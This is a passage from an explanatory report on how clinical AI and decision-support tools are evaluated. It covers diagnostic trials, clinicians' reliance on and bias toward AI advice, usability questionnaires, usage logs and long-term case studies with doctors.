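Some physicians who had access to the tool did not open it. The score gap between physicians who used AI and those who did not was larger than the gap between the randomised groups, with AI users scoring higher. This comparison is weaker evidence because the physicians chose whether to use AI, so users may have differed from non-users in other ways, such as how much effort they put in.

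In most of these trials, clinicians read a finished summary of the case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors spoke to simulated patients and had to ask the right questions themselves. A language model played the patient, and in about half of the 260 consultations a separate assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without, after adjustment. For the doctor's first choice alone, the figures were 57.0% and 47.8%, a difference that chance could explain. Consultations with the assistant took 11% longer.

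Two features of the study favor the assistant. The doctors without it could not look anything up, as they normally can, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes it. The finding that the benefit was concentrated in the hardest cases is also doubtful. The researchers defined a case as hard if the unassisted doctors did badly on it, and each case had only about three unassisted attempts. If those few doctors missed a case by bad luck, it would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would then look better on it even if the tool were useless. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis.

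In these experiments, the tools help clinicians on average, but the benefit varies widely. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with LLMs outperformed clinicians without them on several diagnostic measures. The effects differed between models and types of case, and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished.

### Appropriate reliance

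A change in average score combines wrong answers that the tool corrects and right answers that it leads clinicians to abandon. To separate the two, researchers record each clinician's answer before showing the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with their cited sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

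Reliance can change the result only where the physician and the tool differ and one of them is right. The table shows those cases.

| | Physician accepted the advice | Physician rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right, physician's first answer wrong** (171 cases) | 110 (64%): error corrected | 61 (36%): under-reliance |
| **Advice wrong, physician's first answer right** (48 cases) | 17 (35%): over-reliance | 31 (65%): error resisted |

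Perfect reliance would put every case in the top-left or bottom-right cell. In each row, about two-thirds of these physicians' decisions were in those cells. The physicians improved overall mainly because the tool's advice could correct an error in 171 cases and introduce one in only 48. If those numbers had been reversed, the same behavior would have corrected 31 errors and introduced 61. The benefit measured in such an experiment therefore depends on how often the tool is right in the cases the researchers chose, as well as on how the clinicians behave.

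The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported the tool's answer. When they thought at least one did, they accepted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported it, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The citations may have persuaded them, but this comparison can't establish that, because a physician who already finds an answer convincing is probably more likely both to judge that a source supports it and to switch to it.

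### Why a clinician with a tool can score below the tool alone

The reliance rates explain much of the gap. In an invented example, a doctor alone gets 74 of 100 cases right and a tool gets 90. Both are right in 68 cases, only the doctor in 6 and only the tool in 22. If the doctor accepts right advice 64% of the time and resists wrong advice 65% of the time, they gain 14 cases and lose 2, which leaves them with 86. That is 12 more than the doctor gets alone but 4 fewer than the tool. With perfect reliance, the doctor would get 96 right.

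The best-known meta-analysis on the question, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who perform worse than the AI are also less able to notice its mistakes.

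Clinicians' results also depend on how they use the tool. Wu and colleagues found that physicians who used the chat assistant exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. Including all of its recommendations would have raised their scores above the assistant's. Goh and colleagues, who had refined the prompt for the model working alone, suggested that the physicians in their study may have lacked skill in writing prompts.

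*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial by Everett and colleagues, tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with it than with conventional resources, whether the model gave its opinion first or second, but they did not clearly outperform the model alone. Better design may narrow that gap, but it hasn't yet reliably put physicians using a model ahead of the model alone.

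Some of the gap may also come from the scoring. Both the diagnostic trial and NOHARM gave credit for completeness, and a language model can write out every follow-up step in seconds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may not see it as their job to spell out all the counselling and follow-up, and that their automated grader often counted implied actions as omissions. A doctor can therefore lose marks for not writing down a repeat blood test that they would arrange in practice.

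### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information shows it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

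A tool can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag an abnormality. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer.

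Neither explanations nor training, the usual remedies, has removed the problem. *AI Consilium* reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell when Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed them recommendations from a systematically biased model, and that visual explanations of the model's reasoning did not prevent the drop. In a newer trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received LLM advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without the errors. Because every participant was trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

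These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but they are poor guides to how often it happens in practice. The mammogram readers got wrong advice in 30% of the test cases, far more often than a screening system in use would normally give it. In the experiment by Cusacovich and colleagues, when the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, 56% of the doctors who could see it gave a matching wrong diagnosis, but so did 39% of the doctors who could not. That difference was within the range of chance. A comparison group matters because many errors that seem to come from following a tool's advice are mistakes that doctors also make without it.

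### AICare and the effect of experience

Experiments can also test interactive displays. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, which combines a prediction model with a chart of the patient's risk over time, a list of the factors behind the prediction and a short summary written by a language model. The 16 clinicians worked at Chinese hospitals, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics, and ranged from medical students and nurses to chief physicians. They estimated the risk of death within a year for patients on dialysis, or of premature birth in women carrying more than one baby.

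Each clinician assessed five stored cases with AICare and five with a plain digital summary of the same records. Chance decided which condition came first. The results were mixed:

| Measure | Without AICare | With AICare | Clinicians measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risk judgements | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 |
| Time per case | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | 12 |
| Workload, by questionnaire (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 |
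| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.7 | 16 |

Clinicians felt more confident in their judgements and found the workload lighter, and only these two changes were larger than chance would readily explain. The difference in accuracy amounts to 29 correct answers out of 40 instead of 25, which is not good evidence that the judgements were better.

Experience seemed to change how people used the display. The nine senior clinicians with screen recordings inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the three juniors, and took slightly longer with AICare than without it. The juniors were about a third faster with it. Among the eight clinicians whose accuracy the researchers measured, the five seniors improved from 14 correct answers out of 25 to 20, and the three juniors fell from 11 out of 15 to 9. This would fit a pattern, which the mammogram experiment also suggests, in which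 experts question the tool and novices rely on it. But the juniors' decline was only two answers among three people and could easily be due to chance.

In this study, clinicians judged stored cases in a quiet office with a researcher present. Zhu and colleagues call it a real-world user study because the system was already running in the hospitals.

### From the written case to the clinic

In a written case, someone has already done part of the doctor's work by interviewing the patient and choosing the relevant findings. Goh and colleagues note that this isolates diagnostic reasoning but does not test interviewing or gathering data. Language models probably also look better on written cases than they would in practice, since the models Hager and colleagues tested became less accurate when they had to request the information themselves.

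Clinicians notice that these experiments differ from their usual work. Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from photographs with an AI tool that classified each lesion as cancer, an ulcer or an injury. The researchers had planned to compare two versions of the interface, but they learned more from the interviews about the weaknesses of their experiment. "We don't actually work this way," one senior clinician said, explaining that they would normally see the patient and consider braces, smoking and age. Others said they would consult such a tool occasionally for a difficult case, not for one photograph after another.

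Turchi and colleagues cite research suggesting that an uninterrupted run of cases encourages complacency, so the format of these experiments may create some of the over-reliance they detect. A dentist who opens the tool only when puzzled might examine its answer more carefully. But a clinician with a full waiting room has less time to check the advice than a volunteer in a quiet office. Ten interviews cannot show which effect is stronger.

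These experiments also end once the doctor gives an answer. In practice, a doctor who suspects a rare disease orders a test and reconsiders after seeing the result, so later care may correct a wrong first diagnosis, or the wrong diagnosis may lead to a series of needless investigations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their trial does not show whether RaDaR would change testing, treatment or patients' health.

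Researchers can make the simulation more realistic. *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* (Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which physicians and medical students managed simulated patients with bleeding from the upper gut, which requires quick team decisions. All participants had a risk model, and some were randomly assigned to a version they could also question through a language model. The language model made the system easier to use. The study provides evidence about how teams work, which a written case cannot, but not about effects on real patients.

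The argument for these experiments is that nothing else isolates a tool's effect on reasoning. On a ward, low uptake can hide the value of good advice. In an experiment, everyone can see the same case, and researchers know the right answer and can vary one thing at a time. For example, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast imaging study, randomised clinicians to isolate automation bias at two levels of training. Planting wrong advice in real care would be unethical, and waiting for it to occur naturally could take years.

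That argument is strong for tools that help someone think through a case, such as a diagnostic assistant. It is weaker for a risk alert, which is meant to draw a nurse's attention to one patient while the nurse is busy with another. In a written case the clinician is already looking at the right patient, so the experiment doesn't test whether the alert can do this.

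## Which usability measures tell whether clinicians solve their problems?

Usability testing covers whether clinicians open a tool and can find what they need in it, which an experiment on written cases skips. The international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with "effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a specified context. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. Efficiency is the amount of time, effort, money and other resources they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is how well users' responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations.

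Under this definition, usability is an outcome of use, not a property of the software. A risk display might be usable for an intensive-care nurse with two patients and unusable for a junior doctor covering three wards at night. A usability result therefore applies only to the kinds of users, goals and settings that the study covered.

The goal set for clinicians matters most in a test of effectiveness. Asking them to find a patient's last three potassium results tests whether they can operate the display. Researchers can test whether clinicians can solve a clinical problem by asking them to decide if the patient should stop a drug that raises potassium, but someone has to establish the right decision first.

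The table sets the common measures against the steps in Coiera's chain, from a tool's output to the patient's outcome.

| Measure | What researchers collect | What it shows about the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud session | What clinicians say and do during set tasks | Whether they find and understand the information |
| Task time and errors | Minutes per task, and wrong or unfinished tasks | The same, and the quality of the decision if the task is a clinical one with a known answer |
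| System Usability Scale | Ten ratings of ease of use | Clinicians' opinion of using the tool |
| NASA-TLX | Six ratings of effort and strain | Clinicians' opinion of what the work cost them |
| Trust questionnaire | Ratings of trust in the tool | Clinicians' opinion of the information |
| Uptake log | Whether clinicians open or respond to the tool | Whether they use it |
| Override log | Whether they accept or dismiss its advice | Whether the advice was followed, but not whether it was right |
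| Time to act | Minutes from an alert to an order | How quickly care changed |

Of these measures, only task errors can show whether a clinician solved the problem, and only when the task is clinical. None of the measures includes the patient's outcome.

### Watching clinicians work

In a think-aloud session, a researcher gives a clinician some tasks and asks them to say what they are looking for, what they expect to happen and what confuses them. The method is good at revealing misunderstandings. For example, a nurse might wrongly say that a sepsis score of 60 means a 60% chance of sepsis. She could make this mistake and still finish the task quickly, so timing her would not reveal it.

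ISO defines a use error as an action or failure to act that leads to a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. It avoids the term "user error" because that implies the person is to blame. ISO also notes that people may not know they have made a use error, so a questionnaire at the end of the session would miss it.

Talking takes time, so think-aloud sessions give poor estimates of normal working speed, and a doctor cannot easily think aloud in front of a patient. Richardson, Feldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Live Usability Testing of Two Complex Clinical Decision Support Tools*, tested tools in working clinics instead. They noted that developers rarely do this, that most usability evidence comes from expert opinion and surveys, and that many tools are hard to use as a result.

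Task times and errors are most useful when researchers compare the tool with what clinicians already use. *VIEWER* describes a set of interactive record displays at one of the UK's largest mental health trusts. Staff completed tasks faster and performed better with the displays than with the standard record system, even though the displays were new to them. For a display with no accuracy score, this kind of comparison is much better evidence than a favourable rating.

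A tool can speed up clinicians' work while making it worse. *Data Visualization Support for Interdisciplinary Team Treatment Planning in Clinical Oncology*, a review of tools for the meetings where specialists plan a patient's cancer treatment, describes one application that cut preparation time almost in half. More than 90% of the clinicians surveyed preferred it to the manual process. That is a real benefit if the treatment plans were at least as good as before, but neither figure measures the quality of the plans.

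Some displays are for open-ended exploration, where tasks have no single right answer. For one such display, *Understanding Expert Exploration in EHR Visualization Tools* (2025) had independent clinicians judge the insights that users reported.

### Ratings of ease, effort and trust

The best-known usability questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996 as a "quick and dirty" measure. It has ten statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently", and the even-numbered ones are critical. The score is calculated like this:

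SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (rating − 1) for odd items + sum of (5 − rating) for even items]

Suppose a doctor gives every odd item a 4 and every even item a 2. Each odd item contributes 4 − 1 = 3 points and each even item contributes 5 − 2 = 3 points. The ten items add up to 30 points, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 75.

A doctor who mildly agrees with every positive statement about a tool and mildly disagrees with every negative one gives it a score of 75 on the System Usability Scale. The score doesn't measure how many tasks the doctor completed or how often the doctor was right. *Usability and feasibility of the longitudinal implementation strategy tracking system* sets out the usual benchmarks, in which 68 is about average and 70 to 79 is "good".

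Brooke's paper reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity, according to *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), a page in the HRI Scale Database, a university catalogue of questionnaires. Later studies have found that people answer the ten items fairly consistently. But the scale measures how easy a system seems to its users, and no item covers whether they reached the right answer. *Design and validation of a new Healthcare Systems Usability Scale (HSUS)* (Ghorayeb, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2023) presents a questionnaire developed specifically for clinical decision support. It should help developers spot early the usability problems that could affect patient safety, but it also relies on users' opinions.

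A tool's SUS score can look good until it is compared with the score of an alternative. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* tested an AI assistant that wrote notes for simulated patient handovers from the operating room to intensive care and listed anything the staff had missed. The 20 participants gave the assistant an average of 74.3, which counts as good, but they gave a paper checklist 81.4. The gap is just within the range that chance could explain, so the study doesn't prove that the checklist was better, but it gives no reason to think that the AI was easier to use.

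Low scores are often more informative than high ones. In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout* (2020), 870 US physicians gave their electronic health records an average SUS score of 45.9, far below 68. Only 17% of the physicians invited to the main survey completed it, so the unhappiest may have been more likely to reply, but the score is low enough to justify looking for the cause. In a separate survey, *Electronic Health Record Usability, Satisfaction, and Burnout for Family Physicians*, family physicians rated alerts lowest for usability.

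The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each from 0 to 100, and researchers usually average the six. In *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, the chief surgeon filled in the NASA-TLX after each operation that used an AI navigation aid.

A fall in workload is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the tool has taken over tedious searching or that the clinician has stopped checking its answers. In the AICare experiment, workload fell and confidence rose, but there was no good evidence that clinicians' judgements improved. The performance item doesn't help much, because a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis will rate their own performance highly.

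Trust questionnaires have a similar problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, two forensic medicine specialists reviewed 60 cases with and without a language model's recommendation and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. They gave these ratings before they saw the medical board's recommendation, which served as the reference answer. This order was sensible because ratings given afterward would have partly reflected whether the model was right.

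High trust is a good result only if the tool is accurate enough to justify it. Suppose two tools both get an average trust rating of 6 out of 7, but one is right in 95% of cases and the other in 60%. The second tool's rating suggests that clinicians trust it too much. Even for the first tool, the average does not show whether clinicians follow its correct advice and reject its errors. Researchers can measure that only case by case, as in the dermatology experiment.

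*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people used AI systems that explain their predictions. It found that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, but that there is no consensus on how to evaluate such systems.

### How the DR. INFO pilot reached a score of 81

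DR. INFO is a language-model assistant that searches medical sources and writes answers with citations. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal used it for five working days. Each day they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it had saved them time and improved their decisions. The average ratings were 4.27 for saving time and 4.16 for improving decisions.

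At the end, the researchers asked participants how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to recommend DR. INFO to a colleague. The answers give a net promoter score, a measure from marketing. People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, 7 or 8 passives, and 0 to 6 detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

Only 16 of the 29 participants answered. Thirteen were promoters, three were passives and none were detractors, so the score was 13 ÷ 16, or 81.2. The other 13 could have changed it a great deal:

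| If the 13 who did not answer were | Promoters | Detractors | People counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 13 | 0 | 16 | 81.2 |
| All promoters | 26 | 0 | 29 | 89.7 |
| All passives | 13 | 0 | 29 | 44.8 |
| All detractors | 13 | 13 | 29 | 0.0 |

Corga da Silva and colleagues calculated every figure except the 89.7. They report 81.2 and 44.8 in their abstract but leave out the zero. The true score is unlikely to be at either extreme. In the daily ratings, people who did not finish were slightly less positive about time saved than those who did (4.12 against 4.40). This suggests that the true score was somewhat below 81, but the groups are too small to say by how much.

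The number of people giving daily ratings also fell, from 27 on the first day to 12 on the fifth. The researchers found no change in the ratings over the week, but their test covered only the ten people who responded every day. Losing participants is common in usability studies. In *Usability Testing and Adaptation of the Pediatric Cardiovascular Risk Reduction Clinical Decision*, 29 clinicians agreed to try a tool in their clinics, 19 downloaded it and 14 gave feedback.

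Half of those who finished the DR. INFO pilot said they liked the slow responses least, although participants had generally agreed that the assistant saved them time. A slow assistant may still be quicker than searching guidelines by hand, but nobody timed either method.

Nobody checked whether DR. INFO's answers were right, which Corga da Silva and colleagues call the study's most significant limitation. This makes the other results harder to interpret. Medical students rated the tool 4.75 for helping their decisions, while attending physicians rated it 3.94. The students may have gained more because they knew less, or they may have been less able to spot a poor answer. An independent review of a sample of answers could have helped show which explanation was right. All nine authors work for the company that makes DR. INFO.

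The pilot was a small feasibility test. It showed that some doctors who already used similar tools were willing to use this one for a week, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they made better decisions.

A study can report a large sample and still have few answers to each question. Tytler (2025), in *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value of a UK AI clinical reference*, evaluated iatroX, which answers clinical questions from UK guidelines. The 1,223 "respondents" in the paper's title are answers to single questions, which the website showed on a random tenth of visits. The main questions had between 15 and 58 answers each. The finding that 61% of users saved time is based on 14 of 23 people, with a confidence interval of 41% to 78%.

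Thirty of 40 users said they felt the information was accurate, and nine said they didn't know. People usually consult a reference tool because they are unsure of the answer, which makes them poor judges of its accuracy. Tytler recommends objective checks of accuracy as a next step.

### What usage logs record

Software can log when a clinician opens a tool, responds to its advice or places an order. Logs are cheap to collect, include people who wouldn't answer a survey and don't depend on memory. But they record only clicks, so researchers have to infer anything else, including whether the clinician solved the problem.

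Uptake figures depend on what researchers count. *Effectiveness of interactive dashboards as audit and feedback tools in primary care*, a review of trials in which clinicians could see data on their own care, reports that in one trial 28% of clinicians had used the dashboard at least once. That figure counts a clinician who looked once the same as one who looked every morning. For another trial, the review could report only that 90% of sites had uploaded data, which does not show that anyone looked at the results.

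The iatroX logs show a similar difference. Over 16 weeks, the website had 19,269 users, but people asked only about 40,000 questions across the website and apps, or about two per website user and fewer counting app users. Many visitors probably tried it once and left. Uptake per eligible case is a better measure for a clinical tool, and it should be tracked over months because it often falls once the novelty wears off.

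An override is a decision to dismiss an alert or go against a recommendation. A high override rate can't show whether the alerts are bad or staff are careless, though hospitals often read it as a sign of one or the other. The invented infection alert from earlier flagged 114 patients, of whom 16 had the infection. If staff dismissed 98 of those alerts, the override rate would be 86% whichever ones they dismissed. If they dismissed exactly the 98 false alarms, they made no mistakes. If they dismissed 98 at random, they would on average have responded to only about two of the 16 infected patients and missed the rest.

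To judge whether each override was right, someone has to review the patients' records. The reviewers should use only the information the clinician had at the time, since knowing that a patient later died makes almost any override look wrong. They should also review some accepted alerts, since some of those will be false alarms. If there are too many cases to review, a random sample of overrides and accepted alerts will do.

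Studies that count changed decisions also need to compare them with a reference decision. The legal-capacity study defined a "rework event" as any revision a specialist made to a recommendation before finalising it. A revision can correct a mistake or introduce one, and comparing the revised recommendation with the board's would show which had happened.

The time from an alert to an order measures how fast staff acted, but only in cases where they did act. Suppose staff respond to eight of ten alerts for real infections in one month, with a median delay of 60 minutes, and to three of ten the next month, with a median delay of 20 minutes. The median delay has fallen by 40 minutes, but five more patients have gone without a response. Researchers should report the delay together with the share of cases in which anyone acted. They also have to decide how to handle patients whose treatment started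 before the alert, which was common in the sepsis studies.

### Which measures researchers choose

A working group of the American Medical Informatics Association examined how researchers had evaluated displays of health data. Its 2019 review, by Wu and colleagues, covered 76 publications describing 78 studies. The reviewers placed each study on a grid. One side of the grid had four settings: a laboratory with stand-ins such as medical students, a laboratory with the intended users, a partial rollout, and a full rollout with long-term follow-up. The other side had six types of measurement, ranging from informal comments to task time, accuracy and patient outcomes. These were the most common combinations:

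| Setting | What researchers measured | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, intended users | Surveys with comments and rating scales, plus task time or accuracy | 11 |
| Laboratory, intended users | Informal comments only | 7 |
| Full rollout | Patient outcomes or clinical processes only | 7 |
| Laboratory, intended users | Task time or accuracy only | 6 |

Researchers mostly tested usability in laboratories and measured clinical outcomes after a full rollout. That order is reasonable, but if a display passes its laboratory test and then fails to improve care, outcomes alone won't show which step went wrong. One of the 78 studies combined ratings, task measures and outcomes in a full rollout. Only five publications used usage logs, compared with 30 that used direct observation and 27 that used surveys.

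Nearly half of the publications had 30 users or fewer, and another 28% did not report the number. Small tests are good for finding faults to fix but poor for estimating how often clinicians will get things right. If a confusing label misleads one clinician in four, a test with ten clinicians has a 94% chance of revealing the problem at least once. But if two of the ten make an error, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend small laboratory studies early on, then larger ones, then pilots in real care, with further evaluation after rollout.

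Their search ended in February 2017 and covered only one database. A newer review, *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation Methods for Dashboards in Health Care* (Helminski, Sussman and colleagues, 2024), examined 118 dashboards in routine use, described in publications from 2018 to 2020. The publications described usability testing during development for only 26 dashboards (22%) and reported no evaluation for 34 (29%). Of the 43 dashboards with a purely clinical purpose, 15 had usability testing.

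The two reviews aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues included only tools that someone had evaluated. The newer figures therefore better indicate how often hospitals adopt a display without reporting a test, although some developers may have run tests without reporting them. In the review of cancer-planning tools, 16 of the 49 tools had a systematic evaluation and only eight were established in clinical routine.

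Achuff (2026), in *From Design to Accountable Impact for Data Dashboards in Health Care*, argues that evaluations should cover decision quality and behaviour change as well as usability and satisfaction. Measuring decision quality doesn't require a large trial. *Aggregating Patient Safety and Status Information in the Electronic Health Record* is a protocol for testing a tool that helps intensive-care staff decide when to get patients moving. The researchers will score each clinician on six scenarios with known answers and compare accuracy with and without the tool. They will also measure usability (SUS), workload (NASA-TLX) and acceptability. If clinicians like the tool but make worse decisions with it, this design can detect the problem before the tool reaches a ward.

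## How does a long-term case study with clinicians work?

A long-term case study follows a few professionals for weeks or longer as they use a tool on their own problems and data. Usability tests work best when researchers can set the task in advance, but a doctor searching a year of hospital records often has no fixed task, because what they find first determines what to look for next. Researchers who design visual displays developed this kind of case study and carried out several of them with hospital doctors.

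### Why researchers looked beyond the laboratory

*The Challenge of Information Visualization Evaluation* (Plaisant, 2004), from the University of Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Lab, describes what laboratory tests of visual displays miss. Analysts may study the same data for weeks or months, moving between several tools and talking to colleagues. Laboratory studies usually observe people briefly, and often those people are beginners still learning the controls.

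Laboratory tasks have to be simple enough to finish and score. Plaisant cites a survey of about fifty user studies in which people mostly had to locate or identify something and rarely compare, rank or correlate. Yet people often value a display because it leads them to questions they had not thought to ask. Important discoveries are also rare, so a researcher who watches for an afternoon will probably see none.

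Plaisant and her colleagues first tried to solve the problem in 2003 with a contest in which every team received the same data sets and a list of about 40 general tasks. After five months they had eight entries, and most of the material described the software's features instead of what people had learned with it. The judges found the systems very hard to compare.

Preim and Joshi qualify Plaisant's point about unforeseen questions in *Evaluation of Visualization Systems with Long-term Case Studies*. They looked back over several such studies and found that the experts had always started with clear questions. None of them explored data without a hypothesis, although surprising results led them to further questions. Researchers can therefore write down a clinician's first question when a study begins, but they can't plan for later ones.

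### The MILC method

Shneiderman and Plaisant proposed multi-dimensional in-depth long-term case studies, or MILCs, in *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (2006). The studies are multi-dimensional because they combine observation, interviews, surveys and automatic logs. They are in-depth because the researchers work closely enough with the users to become partners or assistants, and long-term because they run from training until the users are proficient and have begun to change how they work.

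Researchers first run usability tests to find and fix obvious faults. They then recruit three to five professionals who have a real problem and real data, and document how those people currently do the job. Before using the tool, each participant says what would count as success. A scientist might choose submitting a paper, and a hospital doctor might choose a reliable list of patients whose care needs review. Otherwise, researchers could call almost any interesting result a success afterwards.

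HCIL's *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, a guide that draws on the lab's own studies, suggests between an hour and a week of training. Participants then work alone, at their own pace, for one to six weeks. The software logs what they do, and researchers visit or phone to ask what they have learned and what has frustrated them. Shneiderman and Plaisant suggest giving each participant an attractive notebook, partly as a reminder to write things down. They advise telling participants to use whichever tool is best for each job, so that they don't use the new one just to please the researcher.

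Researchers may improve the software during the study, but they have to record each change. Preim and Joshi describe an early stage, in which the software can still change, and a mature stage, in which it stays fixed. If clinicians start using the software differently during the mature stage, the researchers know that new features are not the reason.

Sometimes a researcher operates the software while the professional decides what to do, which HCIL calls "chauffeur mode". This lets a team test whether an idea is useful before fixing every awkward menu. It can't show that a clinician could use the tool alone, so researchers have to report when they used chauffeur mode.

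HCIL also tells researchers to report failed cases and the obstacles they met. A tool may not suit the data, the participant may need to collect more data, or their priorities at work may change. In an early study by Jinwook Seo and Shneiderman, five people agreed to try a data-analysis program for an hour a week for up to six weeks. Two dropped out. A report that omitted them would have suggested that the program never failed, because the other three (a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist) all made what Shneiderman and Plaisant call important scientific discoveries, including a strong link between a gene and body composition.

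### A question about heparin

Taowei Wang (2010), in *Interactive Visualization Techniques for Searching Temporal Categorical Data*, applied the method to Lifelines2, a program for searching many patients' records at once that Wang had built as a doctoral student at HCIL. The program draws each record as a row of coloured triangles along a timeline, with one triangle per event. A user can choose an event, such as first admission to intensive care, and align every patient's record at that moment to see what tended to happen before and after. Bar charts show the number of events of each type in each day or month.

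His most complete medical case was about heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In 0.5% to 10% of patients, it triggers heparin-induced thrombocytopenia (HIT), a sharp fall in platelets, usually five to nine days after the first dose. A negative antibody test for HIT is correct about 98% of the time, but a positive one is correct only about 25% of the time. A more accurate test takes another five to seven days, so hospitals treat everyone with a positive result as if they had HIT.

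An earlier study of 22 patients had estimated that HIT adds at least 14.5 days to a hospital stay. Vikramjit Mukherjee and other doctors at Washington Hospital Center wanted to know whether their own intensive-care patients showed the same pattern. Wang met them three times over six weeks, for about two hours each time, with Plaisant as a second observer. The hospital's database administrator supplied anonymised records of all 841 patients who had taken the antibody test in 2008. They worked in chauffeur mode, meaning the doctors dictated each step and Wang carried it out.

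The doctors first selected patients who had been in intensive care and received heparin. They then narrowed the group in steps, each time keeping patients who were more likely to have HIT, and compared when patients left hospital.

| Group | Patients | Pattern of discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care and heparin | 450 | Starting point |
| Also had a positive antibody test | 93 | More long stays |
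| Also had normal platelets before heparin and low platelets after it | 63 | More long stays again |
| Also had the positive result 5 to 9 days after the first heparin | 20 | Trend broke, with more deaths in the first month |

The doctors had expected stays to lengthen at every step. Wang attributes the exception to the last group's small size and early deaths. Among the 357 patients without a positive test, more than 80% left hospital within a month.

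This only weakly supports the doctors' hypothesis. They compared the charts by eye, and patients who leave hospital early have less time to develop HIT and have it detected, so long stays may partly explain the positive tests. If only 25% of positive results were correct here too, about 23 of the 93 patients who tested positive had HIT.

The doctors then ran an analysis they had not originally planned, checking whether patients who were more likely to have HIT also had more platelet tests, which would have added to the cost of their care. Patients with a positive antibody test had many more platelet tests than those with a negative one, but the number hardly differed among the three positive groups. The hospital could not tell who really had HIT, so it monitored everyone with a positive result equally closely.

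Mukherjee had previously organised such records in spreadsheets and reviewed each one by hand. He believed that using Lifelines2 to choose which records to review could save him tens of hours, but nobody timed either method. The case gives stronger evidence that doctors could use the program to get a usable answer to a complicated question about timing from hundreds of records, with about six hours of meetings. The study used only past patients' records, so it could not show whether the program improved care.

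### What got in the way

The heparin study was the second attempt. The first, with two other doctors and 8,487 records, stopped after about four months. The doctors were busy and often met Wang only once every two months. The database listed 12 types of heparin, and one turned out to be the small doses that nurses use to keep intravenous lines open. The software also couldn't handle the nearly 70,000 heparin events, so Wang had to rebuild part of it.

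Once the doctors could finally explore the data, they realised that too many other things might have made a patient's platelets fall, so they paused the study until they had a narrower question. The second attempt had a narrower question and a doctor with more time, and it took six weeks. Reporting only the second attempt would have hidden how much its success depended on those conditions.

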